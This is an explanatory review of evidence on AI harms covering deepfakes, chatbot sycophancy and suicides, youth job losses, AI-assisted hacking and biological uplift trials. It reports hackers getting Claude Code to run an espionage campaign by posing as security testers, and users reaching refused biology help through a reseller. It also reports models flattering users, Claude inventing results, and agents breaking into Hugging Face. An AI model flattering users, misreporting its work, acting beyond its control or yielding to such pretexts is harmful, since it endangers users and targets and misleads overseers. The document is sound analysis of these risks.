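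General warnings about generative AI understated this harm. Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, yet public debate about deepfakes was mostly about politicians, and neither of the famous public statements on AI from 2023 mentions sexual imagery. Specialists gave better warnings. Computing's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching "tipping point"* reports one from 2024 by an analyst at the Internet Watch Foundation, which was finding almost no AI videos of such abuse at the time but thousands a year later.

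### Chatbots and mental health

A chatbot can harm a user by agreeing too readily. Companies train models partly on the answers people prefer, and people like agreement. If a user believes that strangers are following him, an agreeable model may help him develop that belief when a friend would have told him to see a doctor. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations, and admitted that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked.

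Several families blame chatbots for a relative's death. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle it along with several similar cases. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in them and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm.

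By the time Character.AI settled, none of these cases had produced a verdict on whether a chatbot caused a death. The conversations are still important evidence because they can show that a model gave a dangerous response to a vulnerable person. That is enough reason to fix the model, even if nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first large-scale figures on how often such conversations occur. It estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may have an unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

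OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so the first share is about 1.2 million people a week (800 million × 0.0015), and the share with signs of psychosis or mania is about 560,000. These numbers are less alarming if many of these people would be in the same state without ChatGPT.

In 2023, 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan, according to the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. That is nine times OpenAI's share, but it covers a year rather than a week. The share in an average week would be 0.027% (1.4% ÷ 52) if each of those adults had been planning in only one week, and 1.4% if all of them had been planning all year. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between these figures. It would match the American rate if the average person who made a plan was planning for about five and a half weeks of the year and told ChatGPT about it in each of those weeks.

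The comparison doesn't show whether people who use ChatGPT are at higher or lower risk than other people. Its users live all over the world and are younger than the average adult, and many suicidal people would never tell a chatbot about it.

False alarms make the comparison even harder. Suppose 0.1% of users are suicidal in a given week, and OpenAI's system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and almost half of those would not be suicidal. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

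Even a perfect count of suicidal users could not show whether ChatGPT caused harm, because it would include both people who were already in distress and people whom the chatbot had made worse. OpenAI could report the same 0.15% whether ChatGPT talked a thousand suicidal users out of killing themselves in a week or talked a thousand into it. The suicides of some users don't prove much either, because at the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect.

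A randomised trial could separate the chatbot's effect from the user's earlier state, but suicide is too rare for an ordinary trial to detect an effect on it. At the American rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to follow about 12 million people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. They would also need an ethics board's permission to continue the trial.

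Researchers have instead run controlled studies of milder outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The randomly assigned features had smaller and less consistent effects. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave about 3,500 people models that sought a relationship with the user to varying degrees. After a month, the relationship-seeking models had increased attachment with no discernible benefit to mental health.

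Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Science, 2026) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly. This supports the suspected mechanism fairly well, because it shows that a model can reinforce a user's belief and that users prefer answers that do so, though the effects were far milder than psychosis.

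Chatbots can also help. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Depression symptoms fell by about half on average among those who used it, much more than among people on a waiting list. Clinicians helped write Therabot's training material, and staff monitored the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots. It does mean a chatbot's effect on a distressed person depends a lot on its design.

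OpenAI's own tests support this. *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the company announced stronger protections for teenagers and began sending some sensitive conversations to its more careful reasoning models. By late October, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI chose these cases to be hard, so ordinary failure rates should be much lower. It also set the standard and graded the answers mostly by machine, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, such a large improvement within about two months suggests that much of the bad behaviour was avoidable.

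Early warnings about this harm were too weak, mainly because there were so few. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, but the idea got little attention until the press began reporting cases in 2025. Some later coverage overstated the harm by treating the figure of a million people a week as evidence that ChatGPT had harmed them.

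### What incident databases can count

Incident databases collect cases like these, mostly from news reports. They are useful for establishing that a harm exists and showing how it happens. Developers needed only a few well-documented cases of delusions among chatbot users to know what to test for.

Incident databases are bad at measuring the scale of harm, partly because incidents vary so much in size. A database might list the Grok episode as one incident and a single cloned-voice call as another, although the first involved perhaps 3 million images. Journalists also lose interest in a type of crime once it is common, so the thousandth school deepfake is less likely to enter the database than the first. The databases also don't record how many people used a product without coming to harm, which is needed to calculate a rate.

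Official counts can mislead in similar ways. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of abuse material, received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025. Bloomberg found that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had discovered abuse images in data it had collected to train AI models, so the total is not a count of AI-generated images.

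Bommasani and colleagues recommend formal systems for reporting adverse events, so that governments can monitor what AI does after its release and existing regulators can act on what they learn. Such systems would reduce the dependence on journalists but would still not show how many of the harms would have happened without AI. Drug regulators have the same problem with reports of side effects, so they treat a cluster of reports as a reason to investigate, then compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

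## Job losses

Economists who study AI and employment similarly compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little. Their results look contradictory. Researchers in the United States and France have found young people's job prospects worsening in the occupations most exposed to AI, while others have found hardly any effect.

### Amodei's prediction

Unlike most warnings about AI and jobs, Amodei's is specific enough to test. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in May 2025, he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. American unemployment was then 4.2%, in a labour force of about 170 million, so even a rise to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work.

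The two halves of the prediction don't fit together very well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed the payroll records of millions of Americans in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of their sample, and about 57% of those worked in the more exposed occupations. If half of the young workers in those occupations lost their jobs and found no other work, unemployment would rise by less than three percentage points, to about 7%. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but reaching 10%, let alone 20%, would probably require AI to displace many experienced workers too.

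Nothing on that scale has happened yet. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei could still be right, because he said "could" and the period he gave has more than three years left. But anyone who took him to mean mass unemployment by the end of 2026 was wrong.

### From tasks to jobs

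Economists call a job exposed to AI if AI could save workers significant time on many of its tasks. Exposure leads to unemployment only if employers use AI for those tasks, need fewer people as a result, and then hire less or dismiss staff. The people affected must also fail to find other work.

Suppose a firm employs ten junior analysts, and AI saves each of them 30% of their time. Seven analysts could now do the same work. But if the firm's reports become cheaper and customers order 43% more of them, it still needs all ten. If orders rise by only 20%, it needs between eight and nine. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, describes these two opposing effects and concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect on employment. Radiologists, whose work once looked like an obvious candidate for automation, are busier and better paid than ever, as researchers from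 the Budget Lab at Yale point out in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*.

The Yale researchers also found little correlation between how exposed a job is to AI and how much people use Anthropic's Claude for it. People mostly used the chatbot for coding and writing, and about half the time it helped them do a task rather than doing it for them. But among businesses that built Claude into their own software, 77% of tasks were for automation.

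Firms that need fewer people often start by hiring fewer. If two of a firm's ten analysts leave each year, it can get down to eight within a year without dismissing anybody. The people it would have hired lose out, but layoff counts don't include them.

Most of those affected will be young. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI might affect young workers first partly because it is better at knowledge people learn from books than at knowledge they pick up from years of practice. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested a related idea on the résumés of 65 million American workers. They counted firms as adopters if they advertised for staff to integrate generative AI, and found that adopters hired fewer people into junior roles.

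### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used data from the payroll processor ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups.

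Almost half of this 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Departures fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised them.

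AI is not the only possible cause of job losses. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth and adjusting for other differences.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
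|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses episodes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) uses American government data and a different method, and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025 to interest-rate shocks.

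Over-hiring by technology companies is a weaker explanation. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the gap, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic but had lost that advantage by November 2022. Their decline then continued for more than three years, taking them about 17 points below their earlier position, whereas a correction alone should have stopped once the advantage was gone.

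Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the 95% range runs from about −19 points to +3. The payroll records don't show whether adjusting for education is right. It is if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

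The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. ADP's sample also over-represents large firms, so some young people may have found work at smaller firms outside it.

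The best evidence that AI is involved is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and this pattern weakened steadily with age. Interest rates and over-hiring wouldn't explain this pattern. AI therefore probably explains some of the gap, but 19% is not an estimate of its effect, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present it as one.

### Stability at Yale, in France and in Canada

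The Yale researchers studied the whole American workforce for the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, up to about August 2025. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to have come from exposed jobs. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

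This is compatible with the ADP results, because even the full 19% shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs would amount to only about 1% of jobs in the ADP sample. The Yale researchers acknowledge that their method would detect a large disruption but could miss a small one. It also doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates or over-hiring. They found no overall shift to explain, but two opposing effects could cancel out and leave the total steady.

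In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post, that hiring of young people had declined much as it had in the United States. They studied permanent contracts across more than 1,500 occupations, using a language model to rate how much of each job AI could do. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That meant about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks with workers' age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

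But fewer people also left their jobs. Departures among the same age group fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. For example, if one of the most exposed occupations used to gain and lose 100 young workers a year, it would now gain 72 and lose 77, a net loss of five. If departures hadn't fallen, the net loss would have been 28. The fall in departures may also explain part of the fall in hiring, since employees who stay don't leave vacancies. Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

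Comparing occupations this way rules out any cause that affected all young French workers equally, such as a general slowdown. It can't by itself rule out rising interest rates or the end of a hiring boom if those affected office jobs most.

In November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline. The main reason could be interest rates or something else, and AI could still have had a smaller additional effect in some occupations. Earlier that year, Mehdi and Frenette found in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of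 a job's exposure, though more slowly for younger and less educated workers. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are increasingly struggling to find work.

All four findings can be right, because an effect that mainly reduces the hiring of young people barely changes total employment. The disagreement is mostly about how much AI is to blame for the weak job market for young workers. Swedish research suggests that both AI and the wider economy play a part. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but reports that younger people are losing ground in AI-related fields while employment among older workers rises.

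### Agents and freelance projects

For most of the period these studies cover, AI could help with tasks but could rarely finish a whole project. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

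A rise like that can affect jobs suddenly. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while having an agent try it and checking the result costs $60. A client who tries the agent first pays $60, plus the freelancer's $600 if the agent fails. At a 2.5% success rate, the average cost is $645, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it is about $412, a saving of nearly a third. The agent becomes worth trying once it succeeds more than 10% of the time. An economist who studied freelancers' earnings before that point could correctly find no effect, but the finding would be of little use a year later.

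The client saves money only if checking the work is cheap. If the attempt and the check together cost $300, the client would still lose money at 41.3%. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and a clear end, whereas employees often have to work out what is wanted and answer for mistakes. And most firms will take time to reorganise around agents, in line with the diffusion argument.

Still, the Yale data stop in about August 2025, the French data in March 2026 and the ADP data in June 2026. None of them covers a labour market in which employers could use an agent that scores 41.3%. They are good evidence that AI hasn't already caused mass unemployment, but poor evidence about employment in 2028. They do show that firms can have chatbots for three years and cut far fewer jobs than the exposure scores might suggest, which should carry some weight in a forecast.

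Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect generative AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, based on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two thirds of the firms with 20 or more employees already used the technology.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed American occupations has fallen by about 3% a year since November 2022. For Amodei to be right about entry-level jobs, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from June 2026, reaching half its November 2022 level by May 2030. Employers could cut employment that fast without dismissing anyone, because everyone in that age group grows out of it within four years. Hiring of young people is therefore a better indicator than layoffs or the unemployment rate, which might give little warning.

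## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Payroll records show changes in hiring within months, but nobody keeps comparable records of attackers. Hackers hide their work, and anyone planning a biological attack would hide it even more carefully. Researchers therefore study what AI would allow attackers to do as well as what attackers have done. On that evidence, AI-assisted hacking has already caused harm, although how much difference AI made is unknown. No publicly known biological attack has involved help from AI, and the fear of one rests on tests, trials and forecasts.

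### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available tools. Measuring it requires choosing a comparison group, a task and a skill level, and changing any of these can change the result.

Suppose 100 beginners attempt a difficult laboratory procedure with only the internet to help them, and 10 succeed. Another 100 have the internet and a chatbot, and 20 succeed, so the chatbot has doubled the success rate. If the first group had not had the internet, perhaps only two would have succeeded, and the same chatbot would seem to have increased the success rate tenfold. If both groups had been trained biologists, 80 might have succeeded without the chatbot and 82 with it. If the task had been to write a plan for the procedure, the result would be weak evidence of who could carry it out.

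The harm from uplift also depends on who receives it. A chatbot that doubles the abilities of people who would never attack anyone causes no additional attacks, while a small improvement for a capable group of spies could cause many. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that a claim about biological risk therefore needs both a sound account of how AI would increase the danger and a robust test of that account.

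Researchers have run controlled experiments in biology but have no attacks to compare the results with. There are many cyberattacks to study, but usually no comparison group, so investigators have to guess what the attackers would have managed without AI.

### Hackers and their agents

The first reports were fairly reassuring. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as translation, research and fixing code. OpenAI judged that the models gave them only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offered.

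That had changed by September 2025, when Anthropic detected the operation described in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. The hackers got Claude to take part by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

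The 80–90% figure is the share of the work Claude did, not how much it added to what the hackers could achieve. If human labour were the only limit, cutting it to 10–20% would allow the same staff to run five to ten operations instead of one. But Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Most of their tools were standard ones that anyone can download. A well-funded state group could probably have broken into some of these organisations anyway, so the case is better evidence for AI helping hackers attack more targets than for it helping them attack harder ones.

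Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that security teams should use more AI, so evidence from other sources is useful. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147* describes a Chinese-speaking criminal group, discovered in early 2026, that used AI-generated instructions and scripts to break into web servers.

Anthropic's later cases involve a much wider range of attackers. The company examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they organised AI agents rather than for their technical skill. About two thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse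 of AI* (2026) then described individual operations from December 2025 to August 2026, and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises them.

| Attacker | What happened | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state hackers | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Ran much of the operation and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
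| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Took over 2,100 access tokens, which work like temporary keys, for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Did nearly all of the work |
| Undergraduates at a Chinese university | Found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month | Searched for flaws around the clock |
| A lone activist | Targeted European political parties | Supplied skills that would once have needed a team |

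These cases show that AI-assisted hacking does real damage. In one break-in, the ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and demanded a ransom.

How much of that damage AI added is harder to say. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth, and its evidence is best for speed. One attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. But ShinyHunters was stealing data from large companies years before agents could help. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and warns that they are not typical, so nobody can use them to estimate how common such attacks are. None of the hackers used its strongest models. (The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had no human attacker behind them, so they are evidence about loss of control, not misuse.)

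### The decision to withhold Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos because it had found flaws in every browser and operating system, and the company feared what attackers would do with it.

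Instead, Anthropic gave defenders a head start through *Project Glasswing*, which offered the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. By then, Mythos had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

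Sceptics could point to the precedent of GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions. The fears about Mythos have better support, because Anthropic could show software companies actual flaws in their products, whereas OpenAI was worried about what people might do with fluent text. Still, finding thousands of flaws does not mean that thousands of attacks were prevented, since many flaws are hard to exploit and attackers might never have found most of them.

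As in the dispute over open models, withholding Mythos could only give defenders time to make repairs. Six months later, the owners of most of the world's websites had very little time to make theirs.

### The PHP alarm

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a server without a password. OpenAI called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

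According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers had noticed bugs of this kind in 2024 and left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to build attacks that worked, though news reports credited AI with finding the flaws. Making known bugs exploitable is arguably more worrying than finding new ones, because old software is full of bugs that somebody once judged harmless on the assumption that attackers had limited skill and patience.

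People feared that criminals would take over much of the web before site owners could install the fixes. PHP's maintainers had spent months quietly getting fixes to the biggest hosting companies, but TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that leaked details forced them to publish early. Government agencies and media organisations were among those that took their sites offline. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) rightly points out that this downtime was a precaution and does not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

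The confirmed attacks were far smaller than feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and reports mass activity soon after the release. But that activity included a lot of unsuccessful probing, and the first wave of mass break-ins that Whittaker had expected did not come.

The most serious known case took place on 25 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how an attacker with suspected links to China identified about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 targets, and took full control of 25 servers. Three belonged to a network affiliated with the US government. Dream, the Israeli firm that investigated, found Claude Code installed on the attacker's machines and nearly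 40 scripts that appeared to have been written with AI's help. AI was probably involved, but these findings don't show whether the attacker needed it.

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been an emergency or mass hysteria. It was an emergency, because skilled attackers had working exploits before most owners had the fix. It is harder to judge whether the response was proportionate, as with the millennium bug. The early fixes for large hosts probably prevented many break-ins, but the flaws were also difficult to exploit, and nobody can separate the two effects.

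### Who gains more

In the long run, AI that finds software flaws cheaply should help defenders. A company can use it to search its own code before release, and one fix protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

People install security fixes slowly, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose that each week half of the remaining vulnerable servers get the update. If attackers need four weeks to turn the fix into a working attack, about 6% of the servers will still be vulnerable by then, compared with about 82% if they need two days.

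Mass exploitation within two days of a fix is realistic. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that after WordPress, the popular website software, published a fix on 17 July 2026, the first probe reached ELLIO's decoy servers the next morning and mass exploitation followed within 48 hours. AI is not responsible for all of this speed. In October 2014, long before language models could write such code, attackers began exploiting a flaw in the rival system Drupal within hours of the fix. AI's main effect may be to let attackers move this fast on many more flaws, including obscure ones they used to ignore.

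Repairing flaws is also becoming a bottleneck. Whittaker notes that the foundation behind PHP is receiving more bug reports without getting more contributors. If volunteers can fix ten flaws a month and AI raises the number of monthly reports from eight to forty, the backlog grows by thirty flaws a month. AI can help write and test the repairs, as it did for PHP, but somebody still has to review them, and millions of owners have to install them.

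This suggests that AI will probably help large technology companies, which have the staff to fix the flaws it finds and often get the best models first. Hospitals, small firms and local governments with old software are likely to lose out, at least for some years, and an average over all defenders would hide that difference.

### Biological weapons on paper

A biological attack could kill far more people than a hack. Researchers had no AI-assisted biological attacks to study, so they ran experiments. In the best-known early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), about a dozen small teams played attackers and wrote plans. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Judges scored each plan's viability on a nine-point scale.

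The teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. With so few teams, though, only a very large effect could have shown up clearly, and the results depended a lot on who was in each team. Mouton warned at the time that later models might close the gap, and the study tested models from 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

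OpenAI ran a larger experiment that January with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate written answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Walsh (2024) pointed out that it would have been significant if the researchers had not corrected for testing many comparisons at once. The correction reduces the risk of false alarms, which grows with the number of comparisons. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. But the correction also makes small real effects easier to miss, and for a danger this serious, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm.

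By 2025 models were doing much better on written tests. Jasper Götting and colleagues built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Virologists with internet access answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and outscored 94% of the virologists.

Partly because of results like these, developers began releasing models with stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI with its ChatGPT agent that July, because neither could rule out that its model would help someone make a weapon. In a small trial by Anthropic, novices with Opus 4 scored 63% on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for novices with only the internet.

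Those safeguards were mainly meant to stop novices. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help sophisticated users much, but that it could not say the same of its newest ones. It therefore released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological research, much of which is useful for medicine.

Anthropic also published five cases of working scientists who had used Claude for biological work that could be turned to harm. Most had got around its ban on use in their regions, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. In one case Claude's help was mostly clerical, and in another it drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The cases are weak evidence of danger but good evidence about safeguards. The filters pushed one researcher onto Anthropic's weakest models, which limited the help available. Elsewhere, a service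 that resold access sent the requests Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. A filter on one company's model therefore offers limited protection if comparable models lack one.

### The laboratory trial

Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the first large-scale test of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

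Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone and without instruction, using harmless materials, on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

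Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is surprising, but nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% range for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, but the work proved much harder for beginners than expected.

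The partial results are more favourable to the models. In the easiest core task, keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

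### Why experts' questions and beginners' hands differ

The trial's result looks odd next to the written tests, on which the same generation of models beat most virologists. It contrasts even more sharply with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study in which 57 novices worked on biology tasks that needed only a computer. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without.

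| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | About a dozen small teams | Plan an attack on paper | 0.22 points lower out of nine |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 biologists and students | Answer questions in writing | Slightly higher, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A small group of novices | Plan on paper | 63% against 25% |
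| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based biology | About four times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% against 6.6% |

One explanation is that experts write the test questions. Their question about a failed experiment contains the relevant details in the right technical terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, and can't tell when the answer is wrong. In the trial, models often made mistakes when participants asked them which pieces of DNA to use. Participants with AI requested their materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

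Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample uncontaminated or noticing when cells look unhealthy. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

All this is worse when tasks must be done in sequence, because the hardest task limits the chance of completing them all. Suppose a procedure has four stages, and a beginner has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 10% chance of completing the last. The beginner's overall chance of success is about 7%. A model that made success in the first three stages certain would look highly capable on three of the four stages, but would raise the overall chance only to 10%.

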